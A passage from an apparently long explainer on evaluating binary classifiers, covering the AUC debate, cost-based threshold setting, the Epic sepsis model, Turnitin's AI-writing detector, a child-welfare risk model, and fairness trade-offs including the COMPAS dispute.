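### What AUC assumes about costs

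Hand's main argument goes further than crossing curves. AUC has the attraction of needing no threshold and no cost ratio, so that any two researchers with the same scores will get the same number. He showed that if one reads it as a measure of expected loss, the cost ratios are there after all, and the model supplies them. For a calibrated model with prevalence p,

AUC = 1 − (average regret) / [2p(1 − p)]

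where the average runs over cost settings equal to the scores that the model happened to hand out. If a model gives 90% of people a score of 5%, then 90% of the weight in its AUC falls on users with a cost setting of 5%.

P and Q illustrate the oddity. P's AUC puts 90% of the weight on c = 5%, a cost ratio of 19, and 10% on c = 55%, a ratio of 0.8. P's regret is 0.045 at both settings, so its average is also 0.045. Dividing this by 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 gives 0.25, and subtracting that from 1 gives an AUC of 0.75. Q's AUC puts half the weight on c = 20%, where its regret is 0.08, and half on c = 0, where false alarms cost nothing and any model can reach zero regret by flagging everyone. Q's average regret is 0.04, which gives an AUC of 0.78 by the same calculation.

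When both models are scored with the same weights, the ranking depends on which weights are used. Under P's weights, P has an average regret of 0.045 and Q only 0.0225, so Q is much better. Under Q's weights, Q has 0.04 and P 0.0225, so P is much better. Comparing 0.75 with 0.78 doesn't show which model is better under either set of weights. Hand likened this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then calling the one with the larger number taller.

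Hand's proposed replacement for AUC, the H measure, uses the same weights for every model. The default weights are highest at equal costs and fall towards both extremes. P has an H of 0.23 and Q has 0.05, the reverse of their order by AUC. Hand also found a reversal in real data, using two simple models that predicted whether bank customers would be good or bad. One had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038, and the other had an AUC of 0.591 and an H of 0.035. Both models were barely better than chance and the gaps are tiny, so the example shows that the two measures can disagree but is little evidence of how often they do in practice.

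The default H also makes an assumption about costs, which Hand acknowledged was arbitrary. It puts less than 3% of its weight on situations where missing a case is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, so it would be a poor choice for cancer screening. Hand recommended that researchers who know more about the costs use their own weights and also report the default H for comparison.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the fault lay in an assumption Hand had added. He had supposed that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. Flach and colleagues thought this too optimistic, because users may not know how to find that threshold, and the best one on test data may not be the best in use. They supposed instead that the user picks a case at random and takes its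 score as the threshold, whatever the costs, while cost settings are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The expected loss is then

2p(1 − p)(1 − AUC) + [p² + (1 − p)²]/2

Only AUC differs in this formula between models on the same population. A higher AUC therefore always means a lower expected loss, and the inconsistency disappears.

The proof is sound, but few people would want to run a system with randomly chosen thresholds. Using P or Q this way would flag half of the population on average and produce about 450 errors per 1,000 people, compared with 100 if nobody were flagged.

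In *Threshold Choice Methods*, the same three researchers offered a more practical rule that also leads to AUC. The user fixes the share of people to flag and raises it as missed cases become more serious. The researchers compared two models on a test set, a naive Bayes classifier with an AUC of 0.79 and a Brier score of 0.33, and a decision tree with 0.67 and 0.24. With thresholds set equal to the cost setting, the tree had the lower expected loss, 0.231 against 0.328. Under the share-based rule, the tree's loss was 0.248 and naive Bayes's was 0.188, the lowest of any combination they tried. Naive Bayes ranked cases well but gave poor probability estimates, so it did best under a rule that used only the ranking. Choosing the better model from AUC or the Brier score therefore requires knowing how the user will set thresholds.

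The rule works less well when positives are rare. A user with a cost ratio of 10 would flag 91% of people, which makes little sense when only 2% are positive.

In *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) conceded that AUC is coherent when outside limits force the user to flag a fixed share of cases, as when a fraud team can investigate only so many transactions. A case with a probability of 91% may then be flagged under one model and not under another because of how many other cases score higher. But if the share isn't known in advance, using AUC assumes that every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, which they considered seldom if ever appropriate. They maintained that AUC is incoherent when each decision depends only on the person's own probability, and gave a new version of the argument without mentioning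 costs.

Hand's result shows that AUC cannot be interpreted as the expected loss of users who share a view about costs and set their thresholds accordingly. Flach and colleagues show that other interpretations remain valid, each tied to a particular way of setting thresholds. Neither side disputes that AUC measures the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative. The problem is using that chance to decide which model to buy, which happens on a large scale. Hand and Anagnostopoulos estimated that more than 6,000 scientific papers a year were using AUC, and reported that a rescaled version, the Gini coefficient, was the most widely used measure for credit scorecards in retail banking in the UK and the EU.

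### Matching the score to the decision

Flores and colleagues turn these results into a guide for choosing a score. In their guide, the choice depends on whether the user can decide each case independently or must fill a quota, and on whether the threshold or quota size is known when someone chooses the model.

| | Independent decisions | Fixed number of flags (quota) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or quota uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUC, area under the precision-recall curve |
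| Threshold or quota known | Net benefit, with accuracy as the special case of equal costs | Precision or recall among the top K cases |

Quotas deserve a separate column because a known quota removes the cost ratio from the choice between models. If the user must flag exactly K people, replacing a false alarm with a real case removes one false alarm and one missed case, which is an improvement at any cost ratio. The best model is therefore the one with the most real cases among its top K. With a quota of 100, P finds 55 cases and Q finds about 20, because the user has to pick at random among the 500 people Q scores equally. With a quota of 500, P finds about 75 and Q finds all 100. Q overtakes P at a quota of about 333. Setting the size of the quota still requires a value judgement about the two kinds of error.

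F1 is not in the table and would be hard to place there. Like a quota, it makes the decision about one person depend on everyone else's scores, but no shortage of beds or investigators justifies this.

The guide is useful mainly for exposing mismatches between metrics and decisions. A hospital that can treat every patient above its threshold has no quota, so AUC doesn't suit its decision. The guide's recommendation for uncertain thresholds needs more caution, because the ordinary Brier score and log loss average over error-cost ratios that the hospital would never consider.

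Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers, which gives an idea of the metrics researchers report. The survey covered ICML, FAccT and CHIL, a conference on machine learning in health. The researchers converted the papers to plain text and had the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku read each one and fill in a standard form, recording whether the paper involved a binary classifier, whether it contained experiments, and which metrics it reported.

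| Share of papers with binary classifiers that report: | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

AUC was by far the most common metric at CHIL, where 78.8% of these papers reported it. It came second to accuracy at the other two conferences. According to Flores and colleagues, proper scoring rules appeared in fewer than 15% of papers overall.

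The findings on accuracy and AUC look solid. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, confirmed the pattern, and the researchers checked a handful of papers and found the reporting of these metrics good. But Sonnet was given only the papers that Haiku had identified as containing binary classifiers, so it could not find any that Haiku had missed. Haiku was itself a classifier here, and the paper gives no error rates for it. The researchers also found that it was sometimes a matter of judgement whether a paper used precision and recall as metrics or only mentioned them in connection with a curve.

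The figure for proper scoring rules is much less reliable. The model was instructed to look for the Brier score, log loss and net benefit, but the form it had to fill in didn't include those names. The form did include "mse" and "cross_entropy", which are other names for the Brier score and log loss when a classifier has two classes, so the model may have recorded some uses under those names and missed others. In one paper the researchers checked, the mean squared error was arguably part of training rather than evaluation.

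The survey also cannot establish how often researchers choose the wrong metric, because the right metric depends on the decision each classifier is for. Flores and colleagues say that most real deployments involve independent decisions and uncertain thresholds. In the survey, Sonnet's output suggested that the papers overwhelmingly described independent decisions, but they left this result out of their summary because the question required more complex reasoning.

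## How decision thresholds are set in practice

After choosing a model, a hospital, school or ministry must also choose the score at which it acts. If the score is calibrated, the threshold that minimizes expected loss is 1/(1 + r), where r is the loss from a missed case divided by the loss from a false alarm. A person with a calibrated score of s has the condition with probability s. If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss and a missed case as r units, the expected loss is 1 − s from flagging this person and r × s from not flagging them. Flagging has the lower expected loss when 1 − s is less than r × s, which is the same as s being greater than 1/(1 + r).

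With r = 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. With r = 0.5, a false alarm is twice as bad as a missed case, and the threshold rises to 1/1.5, or about 67%. Of three people with that score, two have the condition. Flagging all three causes one false alarm, and flagging none misses two cases, each half as bad as a false alarm. The two options are therefore equally bad, as they should be at the threshold.

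To use this rule, an operator needs a calibrated score and an agreed cost ratio. Many operators have neither and use a different rule.

### Rules that leave the cost ratio unstated

| Rule | Who usually decides | Cost ratio it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Software default of 50% | Whoever wrote the software, unless the developer changes it | 1, if the score is calibrated |
| Minimum true positive rate | The head of the programme or clinic | The number of extra false alarms per extra case at that point, which rises as the condition gets rarer |
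| Maximum false positive rate | An operator or seller worried about wrongful flags | Found the same way, and also rises as the condition gets rarer |
| Quota | The manager who sets staffing | Depends on the number of places and on who else is in the pool |
| Vendor's preset | The vendor, unless the customer changes it | Unknown, unless the vendor publishes error counts or a calibrated threshold |

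In the screening example of 10,000 people, a director who insists on finding at least 80% of cases has to use setting A, and one who allows false alarms for at most 1% of healthy people has to use setting B. A is better than B only if a missed case is more than about 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm, so the two directors disagree about whether it is, perhaps without knowing it. If the condition becomes ten times rarer and both keep their rules, that figure rises to about 66.5. The first director now acts as if a missed case were worse than 66 false alarms, although the disease is no more harmful than before.

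When a quota determines the threshold, whoever sets the budget also influences the threshold. Setting A flags 650 people and setting B flags 198. A clinic with 650 appointments can use A, but if a budget cut leaves it with 198, it has to use B and miss 60 more cases.

Targets can conflict too. The developers of an emergency department alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages organs, aimed for a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of about 7.2%. According to *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, an earlier attempt had produced so many false alarms that clinicians disengaged. To avoid such alert fatigue, they chose a cutoff of 5% and accepted a true positive rate of 76%. If the scores were calibrated, that cutoff implies that missing a case is 19 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

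### A queue with limited places

A flag helps only if someone acts on it and has time to do so. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) study services in which a flag only makes a person more likely to get in line. They prove that thresholds chosen from prediction metrics alone, even those based on an explicit cost ratio, are generally not the best ones, because they don't change with the number of places or with how people respond to a flag.

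The example has 100 people whose true risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and a model that ranks them perfectly. Each person has a 10% chance of asking for an appointment if the model doesn't flag them and a 60% chance if it does. If more people ask than the clinic can see, it chooses among them at random. The table shows how many real cases the clinic can expect to see under these assumptions.

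| Share flagged | Expected requests | Cases seen with 10 places | With 20 places | With 40 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 15 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 7.1 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| Top 60% | 40 | 6.5 | 13.0 | 26.0 |

If a clinic flags too few people, some of its places stay empty. A clinic with 40 places sees 14 cases if it flags the top 20%, but could see 26 if it flagged the top 60%. If it flags too many, people at lower risk can take places from people at higher risk.

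With 20 places, flagging 30 people is slightly better than flagging 20, even though flagging 20 already fills the clinic. This is because some people come without a flag, and their average risk is low. Flagging ten more people at fairly high risk makes it less likely that places go to unflagged people. The gain is only 0.2 of a case, so in this example filling the places matters far more than adjusting who competes for them.

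Chan and colleagues also ran simulations with records from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, where a physician assistant watches about 200 patients per shift for sepsis. Always flagging the top 20% or 40% of patients lost up to 40% of the benefit of the best threshold, measured in sepsis cases the assistant reached in time. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, a model with a lower AUC (0.806) reached up to 22.8% more cases than one with a higher AUC (0.826).

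The proofs hold under the stated assumptions, but the percentages are less certain. The probabilities that the assistant would check a patient, 10% without an alert and 60% with one, came from consulting a clinician at the hospital. The analysis also assumes that a false alarm does no harm beyond taking up a place. That is reasonable for a quick bedside check but not for an accusation of cheating.

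### The Epic sepsis alert

The model with the AUC of 0.826 came from Epic Systems, a large American vendor of health records software. Epic's first sepsis model scored each patient every 15 minutes. Hospitals could choose which score triggered an alert, according to MedCity News (2021). Epic recommended a score between 5 and 8, according to PcMED Project's *How Does a New Sepsis Prediction Model Compare*.

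*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 6,971 of all hospitalisations (18%).

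These figures imply that the model flagged 843 real cases and 6,128 false ones, a precision of 12%. The model looks better than no alerts to anyone who thinks a missed case is worse than about 7.3 false alarms. But this counts every real case flagged as a benefit, and all but 183 of those patients had received antibiotics in time anyway. If only those 183 count, there were about 37 other alerts for each patient the model might have helped.

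Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Singh considered this definition of sepsis imprecise and not clinically meaningful, but didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong.

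The same threshold performed very differently elsewhere. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested a score of 6 in two county emergency departments in Texas, where the model found 14.7% of sepsis cases with a precision of 7.6%. Staff capacity can also change faster than hospitals adjust their thresholds. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short.

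Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses an ensemble of decision trees instead of a regression formula and is trained using the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis. Each health system can retrain it on data from local patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the new and old versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new model performed better at every site and threshold, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Two other studies tested the new model without showing the scores to clinicians: *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle,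 Maas and colleagues, 2026) at Tufts Medicine, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) at Mass General Brigham. Tufts used the general version with a threshold of 25, which Epic suggests for a first evaluation, and the other sites used locally trained versions.

| Hospitals | Version | Alert threshold | Cases found | Precision |
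|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 6 | 33% | 12% |
| Texas emergency departments | 1 | 6 | 15% | 8% |
| Tufts Medicine | 2 | 25 | 62% | 14.5% |
| Mass General Brigham | 2 | 9 | 82% | 11% |
| Michigan, 2024–25 | 2 | 14 | 60% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 2 | 29 | 60% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 2 | 37 | 60% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2 | 35 | 60% | 20% |

The hospitals' patients and definitions of sepsis differ, so the rows can't be used to rank them. But the last four rows come from one study with one definition, and the score needed to find 60% of cases still ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital that copies another's threshold can't know how many cases it will miss. It also can't calculate a threshold score by putting a cost ratio into 1/(1 + r), because the scores are not probabilities. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk,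 and precision in their data did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

The 60% figure excludes some sepsis cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour for patients who had no blood count yet, which left out anyone who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the model found about 42% of all sepsis cases.

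The rate of false alarms also depends on whether one counts patients or hourly scores. At Tufts, the model flagged about six patients without sepsis for each patient with it. When Tuttle and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each hourly score, they found 24 false alerts per true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The other two teams found a smaller drop, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for individual predictions over similar periods, so 0.62 may partly reflect the general version of the model or the way the Tufts team averaged over hours. The alert burden was still high in both kinds of hospital. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurred within the next 12 hours.

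The threshold of 9 at Mass General Brigham came from another rule, a "balanced" point on the ROC curve. As usually defined, this rule picks the threshold with the largest gap between the true and false positive rates, so a percentage point of each has equal weight. Among the 198,494 encounters in the study, one point of the true positive rate was about 58 patients, and one point of the false positive rate was about 1,927. The rule therefore implies that missing a case is about 33 times as bad as a false alarm. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, where sepsis was more common, the balanced threshold was 18, which implies that missing a case is about 9 times as bad. It is hard to see why a missed case should count almost four times as much in one calculation as in the other.

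More accurate predictions also don't show that patients do better. Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved outcomes. The study compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced the alert, and they thought it had a high potential for bias.

### Turnitin's AI-writing detector

Hospitals usually accept many false alarms to avoid missing a case. Turnitin, whose software checks student essays, made the opposite choice for its detector of AI-written text. EdWeek Market Brief's *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool* quotes its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, as saying that to keep the false positive rate below 1%, "we only flag something when we are 98 percent sure". If that 98% is a calibrated probability, it implies that one false flag is as bad as 49 missed cases of AI writing.

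Turnitin does not report AI writing below 20% of a document. Its *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* gives the reason, which is that the company doesn't want students to face false accusations of misconduct. In Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, called "missing some AI-written text" a trade-off at the core of the design.

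This choice is defensible, and Turnitin deserves credit for stating it. But even with a false positive rate below 1%, the probability that a flagged student is guilty can be well below 99%, because it also depends on how many essays are AI-written. Suppose 10 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and the detector finds 8 of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 10 human-written essays, so more than half of the flagged students are innocent.

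Turnitin checked its false positive rate on 800,000 academic papers written before the release of ChatGPT, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). This is a good method because practically none of those papers contain AI writing, so practically every flag must be wrong. For the same reason, the test can't measure how much AI writing the detector misses.

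The figure also applies only to whole documents in which the detector reports at least 20% AI writing. Chechitelli's *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences* gives a false positive rate of about 4% for single sentences. At that rate, the detector would wrongly highlight two sentences on average in a 50-sentence essay written without AI.

After customers complained about false positives, Turnitin added an asterisk to results below 20% and raised the minimum length of a document from 150 to 300 words. Such changes alter the balance between false positives and false negatives for many schools at once. But a false positive does less harm when a teacher uses the flag to start a conversation, as Johnston recommends, than when a university uses it as evidence in a disciplinary hearing, so the teacher has reason to accept a lower threshold.

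### An unflagged child

A national child-welfare system in Latin America uses a quota to decide which children get an alert. Its model scores 3.9 million children, and local offices in pilot areas receive monthly lists with alerts for the 5% with the highest scores. The auditing organisation Eticas examined the system in 2019 and 2020, but the report was never released. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) presents the main findings without naming the country.

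The developers' headline figure was an AUC of 0.94, which means that 94% of the time, a randomly chosen child who was later separated from their family scores higher than one who was not. At the alert threshold, the true positive rate was 73%, so the system missed 27% of the children who were later separated.

About 3 children in 1,000 are separated. Applied to 100,000 children, the audit's figures give roughly the following result.

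| | Separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |

A caseworker who hears that the model is "94% accurate" may think it misses only 6% of the children it is looking for, when it misses 27%. Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn that the caseworker may then give low priority to an unflagged child about whom a teacher or neighbour has raised concerns. They recommend telling caseworkers instead that the model finds 73% of these children.

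AUC does not depend on prevalence if the scores within each group stay the same, so they are not quite right that the rarity of separation inflates the 0.94. The problem is that AUC summarises the ranking over every possible threshold, while the caseworker sees the results of only one.

The 73% should also be read alongside the rarity of separation and the number of false alerts. Even with no model, only one child in 333 would be separated, so the rate among unflagged children, about one in 1,170, is less reassuring than it seems. For each flagged child who is later separated, about 22 flagged children are not. Whether that is too many depends on what an alert leads to, because an offer of help burdens a family much less than an investigation does.

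Even with a perfect true positive rate, a child the system does not flag could still be in danger. The developers tried five possible targets and chose separation from the family because the model could predict it best, not because it was closest to the harm they wanted to prevent. Many children suffer serious abuse of their rights without entering a separation programme, and the 73% does not count them. The developers also excluded 16- and 17-year-olds and children without parental information from both training and testing. The system still scores these children every month, but neither the 0.94 nor the 73% applies to them.

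## What an average hides about different groups of people

The child-welfare model's true positive rate of 73% is an average over every separated child in the test. The model could find nearly all of these children in one region and only half of them in another, and the average would look the same. An overall error rate is also an average:

overall error rate = sum over groups of (group's share of the test set) × (group's error rate)

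Suppose a test set has 9,000 people from a larger group and 1,000 from a smaller one, and the model is wrong about 5% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20%, or 6.5%, which is close to the larger group's rate but far from the smaller group's. The difference in group size also affects what a developer works on. Cutting the larger group's error rate from 5% to 4% lowers the overall rate by 0.9 points. Getting the same improvement from the smaller group would require cutting its rate from 20% to 11%.

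If someone tests the same model on equal numbers from each group, its error rate rises from 6.5% to 12.5%. Suppose a rival model is wrong about 4% of the larger group and 16% of the smaller, and its vendor tests it on an equal mix, for an overall error rate of 10%. A buyer who compares that 10% with the first model's 6.5% will choose the first model, although the rival is better for both groups.

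*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns of the same effect where a model sorts cases into many categories, because micro-averaging, which pools all the cases, can mask poor results on rare categories. The usual alternative is a macro-average, which gives each category or group the same weight. In the example this gives 12.5% for any mix, but it is not neutral either, because it counts each member of the smaller group nine times as heavily as each member of the larger one.

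### Equal precision or equal error rates

Reporting error rates separately for each group reveals differences that an average can hide, but the reader still has to decide which figures ought to match. One natural requirement is that a flag should be equally reliable in every group (equal precision). Another is that the system should make each kind of mistake equally often in every group (equal true and false positive rates). A system generally can't meet both when the condition it flags is more common in one group than in another.

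Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this with an identity that follows from the definitions of the four rates:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

The false positive rate is the product of three factors, one set by the prevalence p, one by the precision and one by the true positive rate. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different prevalences, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ, except in trivial cases such as a system whose flags are never wrong.

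The table works this out for two groups of 1,000 people, with precision and the true positive rate both at 60%.

| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 500 | 300 |
| Cases found | 300 | 180 |
| False alarms | 200 | 120 |
| People without the condition | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A precision of 60% means two false alarms for every three cases found. The high-prevalence group has more cases to find, so it gets more false alarms, and they are spread over fewer healthy people. A healthy person in that group is therefore more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as one in the low-prevalence group.

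A developer could instead require a false positive rate of 40% in both groups. In the low-prevalence group, the system would then find 180 cases and raise 280 false alarms, a precision of 39%. A doctor or judge who treated all flags alike would therefore be relying on much weaker evidence for some people than for others.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

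1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. People who have the condition get the same average score in both groups.
3. People who do not have it get the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly, giving everyone 0% or 100% and always being right, or if the groups have the same prevalence. The core of the argument takes a few lines. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its prevalence. Let y be the average score of people with the condition and x the average score of everyone else. Then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to

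x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation holds for both groups only when y is 1 and x is 0, which means the predictions are perfect.

Real scores are never exactly calibrated, but Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the groups have nearly equal prevalence. The theorem also applies to human judges, since it doesn't depend on where the scores come from.

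### The same threshold for everyone

The conflict is directly related to how much weight each type of error gets. Suppose a model gives everyone a score of either 20% or 60%, and both scores are calibrated in each group. The 60% score goes to 750 of 1,000 people in the high-prevalence group and 250 of 1,000 in the low-prevalence group. Someone who weights a missed case twice as heavily as a false alarm has a threshold of 33% and flags everyone who scores 60%.

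Precision is then 60% in both groups, but the true positive rate is 90% in the high-prevalence group and 50% in the low-prevalence group. The false positive rates are 60% and 14%, respectively. These gaps arise even though the user applies the same threshold and the same cost ratio to everyone.

To raise the low-prevalence group's true positive rate to 90%, the user would have to flag 600 more of its members, all with a score of 20%. That makes sense only if the user thinks a missed case is at least four times as bad as a false alarm. But the user would still leave people with the same score unflagged in the other group, and so would be weighing the two errors differently in each group. The false positive rate in the low-prevalence group would also rise to 83%, past the 60% it was meant to match.

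A user may have good reasons for two ratios. For example, a missed case could do more harm in a group that has little other access to care. But the user should make that argument about harm openly rather than let a requirement for equal rates determine the ratios.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known case of this conflict concerns COMPAS, a product of the American company Northpointe that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that the scores were biased against Black defendants, and it published the counts behind that conclusion in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. ProPublica counted defendants as flagged if they scored 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, and as reoffending if they were arrested again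 within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to go unflagged. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe (later renamed equivant) rejected the charge of racial bias and defended the scores on their "predictive parity", or equal precision, meaning that a flagged Black defendant was about as likely to reoffend as a flagged white defendant.

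Both sides' figures were correct, and anyone can calculate them from the same eight counts. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so by Chouldechova's identity COMPAS could not have had both equal precision and equal error rates for the two groups. The identity does not determine the size of the gap in error rates. If COMPAS had had the same precision and the same true positive rate for both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. It was actually 1.9 times as high, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders.

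How much the gap matters depends on what a flag leads to. Chouldechova considered a simple policy under which flagged defendants get a longer penalty than others. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added 12 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts. If a flag instead leads to an offer of support, people who are wrongly missed have more reason to complain than people who are wrongly flagged.

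The dispute over race also gave little attention to the cost ratio, which is how many times worse it is to miss a reoffender than to raise a false alarm. Chouldechova cites estimates from 2.6 to more than 15. In a corrected version of ProPublica's data, 841 of the defendants labelled low risk reoffended and 2,681 did not. At any ratio above about 3.2, which includes most of the range of estimates, flagging every defendant would therefore do less total harm than using ProPublica's cut-off. Few people would want a court to do that, which suggests that they give more weight to the harm of a false alarm than most of those estimates imply.

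The corrected data come from Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*. ProPublica had dropped people whom it could not follow for two years, but kept them if they had already reoffended. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the data and raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake is a real example of a changed mix altering the score of an unchanged model:

| All defendants | ProPublica's data | Corrected data |
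|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of reoffending | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Precision | 61% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 65.8% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction, because the false positive rates by race do not change. Northpointe's defence becomes slightly weaker, because precision falls to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants, which widens the gap from about 4 points to about 6. Northpointe did not notice the error when it analysed the data, and Barenstein found that many other researchers had used the files without checking them.

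A test can be equally precise across races and still be less precise for women than for men. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. Northpointe sold a separate version of the test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

### How much fairness costs in practice

The impossibility results leave open how much performance an operator loses by closing one particular gap. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found that the loss can be close to zero. They examined four programmes that had too few places for everyone in need:

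- mental health outreach for people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas, with 500 places
- inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, with 10,000 places
- help for teachers' funding appeals on the website DonorsChoose, with 1,000 places

The first three cases came from the researchers' own work with government agencies, and the fourth was a realistic exercise with public data. In each case, they kept the number of places fixed and gave each group its own threshold, so that the model would reach the same share of people in need in every group. They set the thresholds on data from one period and tested them on a later period, as an agency would have to.

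Before the adjustment, the model in Kansas reached white people in need at a rate 50% higher than others, and the disparity in true positive rates in El Salvador was as large as 250%. The adjustment substantially reduced the disparities in all four programmes and never changed precision by more than one percentage point.

Closing the gap barely changes average precision because it moves places from people just above the threshold in one group to people just below it in another. If 50 of 500 places go from people with a 52% chance of being in need to people with a 48% chance, the programme reaches two fewer people in need, and its precision falls by 0.4 percentage points. The average doesn't show the effect on the 50 people who lose their places, which may matter a good deal to them.

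The result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because Rodolfa and colleagues equalised only the true positive rate, and precision and false positive rates could still differ between groups. They also expected larger losses in programmes with many places, where the people near the threshold are less likely to be in need and closing the gap takes more swaps, and for groups whose needs the available data predict poorly. Four programmes cannot show how common these situations are, but they do refute the assumption that fairness always brings large losses.

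A less encouraging study comes from a public college in Ontario. To predict which new students will fail to finish their programmes, colleges often buy early-warning systems from vendors who don't let them change the model. A college that finds unequal error rates can then only adjust the model's output. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six published methods for doing so. They could not run the methods on the vendor's model, so they trained their own on the college's records and measured the results on 42,138 students.

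The table shows three of the methods. A missed student is one who struggled but got no flag, and so no call from an advisor. (McConvey and colleagues count "predicted to succeed" as the positive result, so they call this a false positive.)

| Adjustment | Groups | Struggling students missed | Successful students flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Domestic / international | 43.8% / 56.3% | 7.9% / 1.9% |
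| Bias mitigation | Domestic / international | 43.8% / 77.3% | 7.9% / 1.0% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Domestic / international | 16.4% / 8.7% | 37.1% / 50.0% |
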